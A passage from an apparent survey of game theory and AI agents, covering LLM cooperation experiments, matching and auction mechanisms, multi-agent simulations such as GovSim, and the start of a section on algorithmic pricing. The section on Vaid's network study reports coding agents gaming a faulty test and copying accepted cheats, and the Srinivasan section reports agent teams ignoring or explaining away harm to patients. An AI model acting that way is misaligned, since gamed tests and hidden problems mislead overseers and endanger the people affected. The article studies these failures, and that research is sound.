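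In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 faced a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection. When the researchers told it in advance what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds, so it wasn't just slow to see the pattern. Defecting was also the most profitable reply, since the program never retaliated, so the test can't distinguish a grudge from selfishness. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in the third round. People are also more forgiving when they know that a defection may have been an accident.

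The turn-taking game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players earn something only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often solve it by alternating. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a program that alternated, even though it could predict the program's moves. GPT-4 coordinated better when the researchers asked it to state its prediction before choosing. A principal could therefore improve an agent's play by changing the order of its output, without giving it new information.

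Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) reached a different conclusion about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Nicer Than Humans*. Tewolde and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that earlier models were especially forgiving and slow to retaliate compared with people. How forgiving a language model is evidently depends on the model and the prompt.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

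Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four models with counterparts that reason in this way. They described each game to the models without giving a goal, and told them it was uncertain which strategies were preferable and whether the players would interact again. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and can give them to the other, who receives double. The payoffs are those in the first section multiplied by 100. In their public goods game, four players each keep 100 points or put them in a fund that doubles them and divides the total equally among all four. In the dictator game, the model decides how much of its 100 points to give away.

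The table shows the average percentage the model gave away and the percentage of trials in which it cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Model pair | Dictator game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o → o1** | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking** | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 → R1** | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
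| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking** | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, but the developer mattered at least as much. Claude cooperated in 96 trials even with reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 without it. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o gives weaker evidence about reasoning, because the two models also differ in their training. With Claude, the researchers only switched reasoning on, and the effect was small. But prompting GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps reduced its cooperation in the public goods game from 96 to 33 per cent.

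The dictator results suggest that "greed" does not quite describe some of these models. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, giving away a point lowers the dictator's payoff by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so a dictator shares equally if β is above 1/2. DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half on average. The o1 model gave nothing in 16 trials and, judging by the mean and spread of its gifts, half in the other 84. Yet both models usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a β above 1/3 is enough for a player to reciprocate cooperation. A player that dislikes being ahead but expects its partner to defect would behave this way. "Greed" describes Gemini Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 better, because they also gave much less as dictators, when they had nothing to fear from a partner.

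GPT-4o's choices imply a stronger aversion to being ahead (β) than to being behind (α), the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume about people. It split its points equally in 99 of 100 dictator games, which implies a β of more than 1/2. As a responder in the ultimatum game, the minimum it would accept averaged 10 points out of 100, which implies an α of only about 0.125. A principal might not want an agent that readily gives up an advantage and tolerates being far behind.

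Groups also earned less when they contained more reasoning models. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model, play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but GPT-4o then reduced its own contributions. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 per cent.

### Rewards and punishments

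*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added punishment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, again without instructions about what to aim for. In each round, every agent chose a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to add 1 to another member's payoff or subtract 3 from it.

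The human figures in the table come from the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues on which the researchers based their design. The share of humans choosing sanctions is from the final rounds.

| Player | Average contribution | Chose sanctions (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93 | 1.66 |
| **Llama 3.3 (70B)** | 18.7 | 100 | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98 | 0.00 |
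| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28 | 0.60 |
| **o3-mini, low reasoning** | 9.3 | 43 | 0.22 |
| **o3-mini, medium reasoning** | 11.1 | 100 | 0.71 |
| **o3-mini, high reasoning** | 12.6 | 70 | 0.88 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason often fail to sustain cooperation. But in their own results, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, although they could afford only one run at the highest setting. Something other than reasoning in how OpenAI trained its reasoning models may explain part of their difference from GPT-4o.

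All the models used rewards more than punishments, while people did the opposite. If all seven agents are in the group with sanctions, one that contributes nothing gains about 15 tokens. One punishment token from each of the other six costs it 18, so mild punishment by everybody is enough to deter free-riding. A reward of 1 token costs the giver 1 token, so rewards only transfer tokens between agents. Llama's cooperation therefore didn't rest on a strong deterrent, and a free-rider joining the group might have done well. But punishment wastes tokens when it fails to deter. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini averaged 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

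### Defaults and instructions

These two experiments measure what a model does by default, when the prompt gives no goal. The models that nearly always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-shot games were told to maximise their own points.

Tewolde and colleagues interpret their result as a change in the trend, because non-reasoning models now defect too. They suspect that developers train all recent models on text generated by reasoning models. But their instruction may account for much of the change. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 per cent of Li and Shirado's trials but only about half the time in Tewolde and colleagues' version, which used the same relative payoffs. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. A clean replication would test the newest models on Li and Shirado's original prompts, with and without the instruction.

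When a principal tells an agent to "handle the negotiation" without stating any priorities, we can't predict what the agent will do from an experiment in which the researchers specified a selfish goal.

### Do agents report their preferences truthfully?

Selfishness is less of a problem in markets whose rules reward honesty. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy. Economists have designed such mechanisms to match students with schools and doctors with hospitals, but people often misreport their preferences anyway.

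Suppose three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each. Ann and Bob both rank them X, Y, Z, and Cal ranks them Y, X, Z. School X gives priority to Bob, then Ann, then Cal, and Y gives priority to Ann over Cal. Under the Boston mechanism, which the city of Boston once used, schools fill their places immediately. Ann and Bob apply to X, which takes Bob, while Y takes Cal. Ann then applies to Y, but it is full, so she goes to Z. If she had falsely ranked Y first, she would have got a place there, because Y gives her priority over Cal.

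Under deferred acceptance, no acceptance is final until the process ends. X provisionally keeps Bob, and Y does the same with Cal. When Ann applies to Y, Y takes her and drops Cal. Cal then applies to X, is rejected, and goes to Z. Ann gets Y by telling the truth. The result is also stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got.

Hoshino and colleagues tested whether language models understand the difference. Five agents applied for five places in a job market, a high-school admissions market or a nursery market, with full information about everyone's preferences. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 without reasoning or on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, they also negotiated freely in text for up to 30 rounds. When the experimenters chose who talked to whom in these negotiations, at most 60 per cent of trials in any condition ended in a stable match, compared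 with at least 86 per cent under deferred acceptance.

The agents received the same instructions for deferred acceptance as people had in an earlier experiment. In comparable markets, the agents reported truthfully 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for people. In random serial dictatorship, where applicants take turns picking in a random order, 99 to 100 per cent of the agents' reports were truthful. Earlier studies with people found 40 to 60 per cent, though with different instructions.

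Under the Boston mechanism, both models frequently misreported their preferences and often got better places by doing so. A city that relies on families being too honest or too busy to manipulate its school admissions could therefore have trouble once families have AI agents fill in the forms.

The agents did worse with complicated rules. In top trading cycles, each applicant points to a favourite school, each school points to the applicant with the highest priority, and each applicant in a closed loop gets the school they pointed to. This mechanism is strategy-proof, but Gemini typically reported truthfully only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. With a modified form of deferred acceptance in which lying can sometimes help, the agents were truthful 87 per cent of the time and their lies often backfired. GPT-5.2 also misreported more in the job market than in the two school markets, although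 the rules and preferences were the same.

### A simpler way to ask

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy because the bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price a winner pays. Suppose a bidder values the item at 30. If they bid 25 and the best rival bid is 27, they miss a gain of 3. If they bid 35 and the best rival bid is 32, they win but overpay by 2.

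In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave this auction to four older models, with three bidders per auction and values of up to 49 dollars. All four bid too little, by 0.5 to 5.3 dollars on average, whereas people tend to bid too much. The models' most common written plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bid. GPT-4o stated this plan about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

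The researchers then replaced the sealed bid with a rising price. At each price, bidders only had to say whether they would stay or leave, and the last one remaining won. The average shortfall dropped to between 0.1 and 1.2 dollars. This format is "obviously strategy-proof", a stronger property that the economist Shengwu Li defined in 2017. At any point where a player could abandon the honest strategy, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. A bidder with a value of 30 gets nothing by leaving at 20 and can't lose money by staying until 30. Sealed bids lack this property because an honest bid may win nothing, while a lower bid might win at a low price.

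Explanations helped too. When the prompt stated that the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, the average error fell from 3.20 to 1.95 dollars, though this improvement is less certain after allowing for the twenty prompt changes the researchers tried. In deferred acceptance, errors in the submitted rankings fell from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent when the prompt stated that a rejection only redirects an application. But asking the models to think about their opponents raised the average error in the auction from 3.16 to 3.93 dollars. Level-k reasoning has no use in a game with a dominant strategy, and here it gave the models more opportunities to make mistakes.

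Newer models need less help, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid almost exactly their values in the standard version. But when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to 8.7 dollars. In its plans, it often derived the equilibrium of the wrong auction, in which winners pay their own bids and each of three bidders should offer two thirds of its value. The two GPT-5 models did not make this mistake. A platform that wants honest bids therefore has to test its wording on each model, even if the rules are strategy-proof.

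### Diffusion of responsibility

Social psychologists have studied why people in a group may fail to help when any of them would have helped alone. Economists model one possible reason as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of *n* players can pay a cost *c* to secure a benefit *v* for everyone, and one volunteer is enough. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, each is indifferent between acting and waiting. This requires *c* to equal *v* times the probability that none of the others act:

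(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*v*,

where *p* is each player's probability of acting. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, a player on its own always acts. Nobody acts 4 per cent of the time in a group of two and 16 per cent of the time in a group of eight.

Srinivasan and colleagues found similar behaviour in the teams of coding agents introduced in the first section. In their sepsis task, treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. The targets were to spend at most 1,000 dollars per patient on average and to catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, but the budget allowed the program to treat only 14, so it could catch at most half of the cases.

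The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program and what it did if it found that patients would be harmed. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run such tests, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, these behaviours account for a substantial part of the safety gap between teams and single agents.

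Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. A designated safety lead with the authority to change any agent's files worked better.

The volunteer's dilemma probably doesn't explain these failures, because the agents shared a goal and none individually benefited from staying silent. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train models to follow specifications closely, and that keeping to an assigned module is often sensible. A bystander who hopes someone else will make the effort and an agent that regards the problem as outside its task can behave the same way. Appointing one responsible agent helps in both cases, but paying agents to speak up would help only in the first.

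### Similar behaviour, different causes

The same question arises about Li and Shirado's results. Their title comes from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, in which people who decided faster contributed more to a public good. Researchers still dispute whether this shows that people are generous by intuition and selfish on reflection. For language models, Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback teaches generous first answers, while reasoning techniques retain a competitive bias from the poker programs in which they originated. The poker explanation is speculative. A model that works through a Prisoner's Dilemma step by step may instead be reproducing the textbook solution, which is to defect.

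Hadfield and Koh expect language models to show human-like choices and biases, because the models learn from economics textbooks and from accounts of how people behave. But they warn economists against simply relabelling the people in their models as AI agents, since even small differences in behaviour can grow once many agents respond to one another. In the auction experiments, for example, the older models erred in the opposite direction from people.

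Models may also be recalling these games from their training data, which makes the experiments harder to interpret. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is among the most discussed games. Some of Hoshino and colleagues' agents named the matching mechanism and its dominant strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. Neutral labels such as F and J hide a game's name but not its payoffs, so a model could still recognize the game. Published texts recommend defecting in a single round and cooperating in repeated play, so memory could produce either result.

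Researchers can check for this by describing a game differently without changing its rules. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected, so those patterns don't depend on one familiar description. Claude Sonnet 5 failed a comparable test in the auction. If a model plays the right strategy only in games it recognises, its score on the textbook version overstates how well it will do in a real negotiation, where nobody tells it which game it is playing.

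## Simulating populations of agents

Most of the games so far were small enough to solve by hand. This becomes impractical when players are numerous, differ from one another or see only part of what the others do. A game with 20 players and 10 strategies each has 10²⁰ possible combinations of choices. Researchers can instead write a program that plays out the rules, run it many times and record what happens. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) point out in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that an analyst who wants a formula has to reduce a market or conflict to a few features, while a simulator can keep much more of its complexity. But the results hold only for the settings the researchers simulated.

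### Three kinds of simulated player

The simplest simulated players follow fixed rules, as the programs in Axelrod's tournaments did. They need very little compute, and a researcher can trace any outcome to the rule that caused it. They are useful for studying how known strategies fare against each other, but they can only use the strategies their designer gave them.

Reinforcement learners start without a strategy and learn one from reward. They suit problems where nobody knows a good strategy, such as finding loopholes in a tax code or setting prices (see the next section). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that these algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can settle on a poor strategy without any sign of failure.

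Language models can play a game from a written description, without training for that game. They suit settings where agents negotiate, propose rules or interpret messages. But every decision requires a call to the model, which gets expensive with hundreds of agents and many rounds.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this cost by calling the model only to create strategies. The model describes a strategy in words and then translates it into Python code, which plays all the rounds. A developer can also read and test the code before deploying it.

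### The main tools

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| **Gambit** | A finite game, as a payoff table or a tree | Its Nash equilibria or quantal response equilibria |
| **OpenSpiel** | A game written in code and an algorithm to solve or learn it | Strategies, and how much an opponent could gain against them |
| **Melting Pot** | Agents trained by reinforcement learning | Their scores with unfamiliar partners |
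| **Concordia** | Descriptions of agents and a setting, and a language model | A record of events in words, plus tracked quantities such as money |
| **AI Economist** | A simulated economy and a goal for its government | A tax schedule and the incomes it produces |

Gambit, which Richard McKelvey began in the 1980s, solves games exactly or numerically, so the whole game must fit into a table or tree. DeepMind released OpenSpiel in 2019 for games too large for that, such as poker. DeepMind's Melting Pot tests whether agents have learned to cooperate in general or only with the partners they trained with. Its second version, from 2022, has more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios.

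In Concordia, language models play the agents, and a "game master" decides what their actions lead to. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024), which compares Concordia agents with reinforcement learners, explains that observations, actions and events are all plain text. The game master can also track quantities such as money exactly. The original paper, *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), recommends the approach for social situations that depend on communication and common sense. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes a newer design in which users assemble agents and game masters from interchangeable components, so the same software can run a strict test or an open-ended story.

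Salesforce researchers released the AI Economist in 2020. In its simulation, workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, while a government sets income tax rates and redistributes the revenue. The workers and the government both learn by reinforcement, so each adapts to the other's behaviour. The researchers measured the outcome as productivity multiplied by equality, and the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. Some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, a strategy that a hand-written model would have included only if its author had thought of it.

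### From simulated games to equilibria

A simulation can produce almost any outcome if the researcher is free to choose how the agents behave. Wellman and colleagues therefore look for behaviour that rational players would stick to. They use a simulator to fill in a payoff table and then solve the table like any other game, a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis.

In their example, three bidders compete for three goods, which an auctioneer sells one after another. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The first step is to choose a few strategies, which here are to bid 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the value that the next good would add to what the bidder has already won.

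The second step is to simulate every match-up. Three strategies for three bidders give 27 combinations, but only 10 are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues ran each one 10,000 times. The third step is to enter the average payoffs in a table. Each row below is one bidder's strategy, and each column is the other two bidders' strategies.

| | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 | 50, 50 | 50, 70 | 70, 70 |
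|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bids 30%** | 51.5 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| **Bids 50%** | 44.2 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| **Bids 70%** | 28.9 | 27.0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

The fourth step is to solve the table. Bidding 70 per cent is the worst choice in every column, so we can eliminate it. In the three columns that remain, 30 per cent always beats 50, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to bid 30 per cent. However, when the other two bid 50 per cent, its advantage is only 0.1. If sampling error had reversed the order, everyone bidding 50 per cent would have been a second equilibrium.

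The fifth step is to look for a strategy that does better against the current solution, add it to the list and repeat. When the other two bid 30 per cent, a bidder who tries 40 per cent earns 50.5, less than the 51.5 from staying at 30, so the equilibrium doesn't change. Averaging the payoffs from 30 and 50 per cent instead of testing 40 would have given 47.9, which is 2.6 points too low. The next bid to test should be below 30 per cent, the lowest on the list, because the table can't show whether 20 would be better.

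Researchers can automate the last step by training a reinforcement learner against the current equilibrium. DeepMind researchers introduced a widely used version of this loop, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in 2017.

The number of strategy combinations grows quickly. Twenty interchangeable players choosing among the same 10 strategies have about 10 million distinct combinations. But checking a proposed equilibrium in which everybody plays the same strategy requires only 10 of them, the proposal itself and the nine in which one player switches to another strategy.

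The *CoopEval* experiments by Tewolde and colleagues follow the same method up to the fourth step, but leave out the search for new strategies.

### How strategies spread in a population

A payoff table can also show which strategies would spread under replicator dynamics, where strategies that earn more than average become more common. In a small example, punishers and defectors play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that continues after each round with probability δ = 0.8. Punishers play grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the other player defects and then defect in every later round. Defectors always defect.

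As calculated earlier, two punishers earn 10 each over an average of five rounds, and a defector earns 7 against a punisher. The punisher earns only 4 in that match, because it gets nothing in the first round. Dividing by five gives the payoffs per round:

| | Against a punisher | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Defector** | 1.4 | 1 |

If punishers make up a share *p* of the population and players meet at random, the average payoffs are

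punisher: 2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 + 1.2*p*

defector: 1.4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 0.4*p*.

The two strategies' payoffs are equal when 0.8*p* = 0.2, where *p* is the punishers' share of the population, so punishers spread only if they start above 25 per cent. If each strategy's share in the next generation is proportional to its total payoff, punishers starting at 30 per cent rise to 30.7 per cent after one generation, pass half after 12 and reach 90 per cent after 21. Starting at 20 per cent, they fall to 19.4 per cent after one generation and eventually disappear.

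The required starting share is (1 − δ)/δ. This is 11 per cent when δ is 0.9, 43 per cent when δ is 0.7 and 100 per cent when δ is 0.5. A δ of 0.5 is also the threshold for grim trigger in the section on repetition.

In the same game, the loop in empirical game-theoretic analysis can miss cooperation. If the analyst starts with only the strategy of always cooperating, the best reply is always defecting, which earns 3 per round, so the analyst adds it. Defecting now dominates the table, and no new strategy earns more against defectors than defecting does. The loop therefore stops before the analyst tests punishers, although a population of punishers is also an equilibrium, in which everyone earns twice as much as in a population of defectors.

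Willis and colleagues used a similar selection process to study what happens when people copy successful AI agents. They simulated 512 users, each with one of three models and an instruction to be either selfish or mindful of the group. The agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64, and users then tended to copy the settings of others who had earned more. The table shows the population's final welfare on a scale from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 100 (the best).

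| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65 | 4 |
| **Preventing a disaster** | 57 | 23 |
| **Shared resource** | 91 | 15 |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish agents. Part of this result comes from the payoffs. In the public goods game, the fund doubles every contribution and divides it equally, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of a stronger temptation not to contribute. In real groups, though, the two often occur together, since one user's restraint matters less when thousands share a server.

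### GovSim and its successors

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known simulation of language models sharing a resource. Five copies of a model play fishermen on a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents each decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other scenarios apply the same dynamics to a pasture and a polluted river.

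Each agent can take 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over a 12-month run. If each tries to take 12 tons a month instead, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month's regrowth and 40 after the second. The agents take the rest in the third month, by which point each has caught only 32 tons in total.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs per scenario. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 per cent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent. Most of the other models never did. Agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more than those that could. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

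The researchers also tried a principle from moral philosophy, asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. But that amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents then no longer had to calculate, so the improvement may have little to do with moral reasoning.

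These models are now well out of date. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with several of them and found the same successes and failures. It also tested groups that mixed models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent preserved the fish stock in every run, because the DeepSeek agents persuaded the GPT-4o-mini agent to catch less and reduced their own catches when necessary. With two DeepSeek agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock collapsed in the first month.

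Newer models do better, but not reliably. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent needs 7 tons a month to stay in the game. The lake lasted all 12 months in 72.5 per cent of runs, and in 52.5 per cent of runs it lasted and nobody starved. When agents could write laws in Python and vote on them, the share of runs where the lake lasted and nobody starved rose to 75 per cent, though this increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

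When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, laws did not help, and only 1 of 40 runs ended without starvation. The agents often proposed laws to expel a member but voted down nearly all of them. Starting with 100 tons in a common treasury raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, because the agents could then pass laws to share the reserve instead.

Equal power among agents also makes the original test easier. In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents draw money from a pool that regenerates like GovSim's lake. Taking 3 dollars earns an agent 1 point but lowers its share of what remains by 0.75 points, so it gains 0.25 points while the other three together lose 2.25. When all agents had the same powers, five of the six models in the main results preserved the pool in every run. When one agent, the "king", moved last and could take everything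 left, only GPT-4o preserved the pool in every run, and GPT-5 went from preserving it in every run to preserving it in none.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), GovSim agents voted in each round for a leader with a written harvesting policy. Elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6 per cent and a measure of welfare by 55.4 per cent. These leaders could propose limits but, unlike Borah's kings, had no power to take more than anyone else.

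### How cheating spreads through a network

In GovSim, every agent sees what all the others do. Agents in large teams are more likely to see only the work of a few neighbours. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies how cheating spreads in such networks. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report a task they could not complete. When agents running on GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

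Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all on that model. Every agent could see the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. In some networks the honest agents also posted warnings that the test was faulty.

When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. With warnings, the share in that later round was 12 per cent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Cheating spread somewhat further when Vaid linked agents at random than when an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but there were too few networks to be sure of the difference.

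Punishers in the earlier example need a quarter of the population before they can spread, because they lose out when they meet defectors. Copying a cheat has no such threshold, so it can spread from very few agents. But the planted cheater can't explain all the cheating in Vaid's networks, because 11 per cent of agents cheated in the first round and its six neighbours made up only about 3 per cent of the agents that were not planted. A separate experiment suggests that seeing others fail can also lead agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. A network of agents that are all stuck on the same problem may therefore start cheating without any bad example.

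Vaid's smaller experiments give stronger evidence of causation, because they changed one thing at a time. When a shared record contained a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of 172 agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated. The label seems to act as permission, while the code shows agents a method that works, so agents can still learn the method from a rejected cheat if they can read it.

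Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When the record showed one cheater and had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

These results may not hold for other models or tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. But when agents solved two problems in one conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem went on to cheat on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

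### Wording, settings and missing strategies

Small changes to a prompt can reverse the result of a simulation. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where agents must remove rubbish, and kept the mathematics the same. Of the 11 models they tested in both versions, 3 survived every run of the fishery and 8 survived every run of the house. Some agents in the house proposed a rota, but none did in the fishery, perhaps because people in the models' training data often share chores that way. Rehm found that one sentence of framing could change how often agents voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. A survival rate from a single prompt is therefore a weak basis for comparing models, and researchers should report the range across several wordings.

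Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with numerical settings. Rawat notes that small details of the code can determine whether an algorithm converges. Researchers can at least test the algorithm first on a problem with a known solution.

Leaving out a strategy can be just as misleading. A population of punishers looks secure in the example with punishers and defectors, but that example leaves out players who always cooperate. Among punishers, these cooperators earn 2 per round, as punishers do, so selection doesn't remove them and their numbers can drift upwards by chance. A defector earns 3 per round from each cooperator. Once cooperators exceed 37.5 per cent of the population, a defector averages more than 2 and can invade.

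### Language models as substitutes for people

Some economists want to use simulated agents to learn about humans. In 2023, John Horton proposed treating a language model as *homo silicus*, a counterpart to the *homo economicus* of economic theory. A researcher gives the model a budget, information and preferences, and observes what it does. Horton asked GPT-3 questions from well-known experiments, such as whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and its answers were broadly similar to people's. He mainly recommended the method for cheap pilot studies before an experiment with people.

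Critics accept that language models can produce human-like average answers but doubt that they reproduce much else about human populations. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer an American opinion survey in the role of different respondents. The averages were close to the real ones, but the answers varied too little, the relationships between variables were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results three months later. Borah cites SimBench, a benchmark on which language models match human behaviour only modestly. Faulkner and colleagues add that simulations of American elections may succeed because the results were in the models' training data.

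Lack of variety is a particular problem for game theory, because outcomes often depend on a minority. In Rehm's and Piatti's experiments, all the agents in a group were copies of one model. A human village would probably include some people who overfish and some who confront them, and whether the fish run out could depend on how many there are of each.

The objection has less force when the question is about AI agents, because the language model is then the subject of the experiment rather than a substitute for a human subject. The simulated agents still need to have the same model, instructions and tools as the agents people will deploy. But many studies of AI agents also contain assumptions about people. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, language models wrote the strategies, but a formula determined how users copied one another. When a user was compared with someone earning 0.1 more,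 on a scale from 0 to 1, the user switched to that person's strategy 52.5 per cent of the time. When the other person earned 0.1 less, the user switched 47.5 per cent of the time. The results were sensitive to how strongly users responded to such differences, although larger groups remained riskier. Only data on how people choose and instruct their agents could show how strong a response is realistic.

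## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Most earlier sections were about ways to make cooperation easier. With pricing, the aim is to make it harder, because two sellers that keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Pricing is also the subject with the best mix of theory, simulation and data from real markets.

### The competitive price

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost 1 each to produce, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge 1.50, they share the customers. A seller that cuts its price to 1.49 gets all of them and almost doubles its profit. The other then has a reason to charge 1.48, and the undercutting continues until the price is about 1, the marginal cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand.

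If the goods differ, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some customers, so the equilibrium price is above marginal cost. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied such a market, and several later experiments build on it. Both sellers have a marginal cost of 1, and the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

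q₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) / [exp(4(2 − p₁)) + exp(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. This is the formula language models use to pick tokens, with a product's quality minus its price in place of a token's score. The table shows profits per 100 potential customers.

| | First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
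|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| **Monopoly prices** | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| **First seller undercuts** | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

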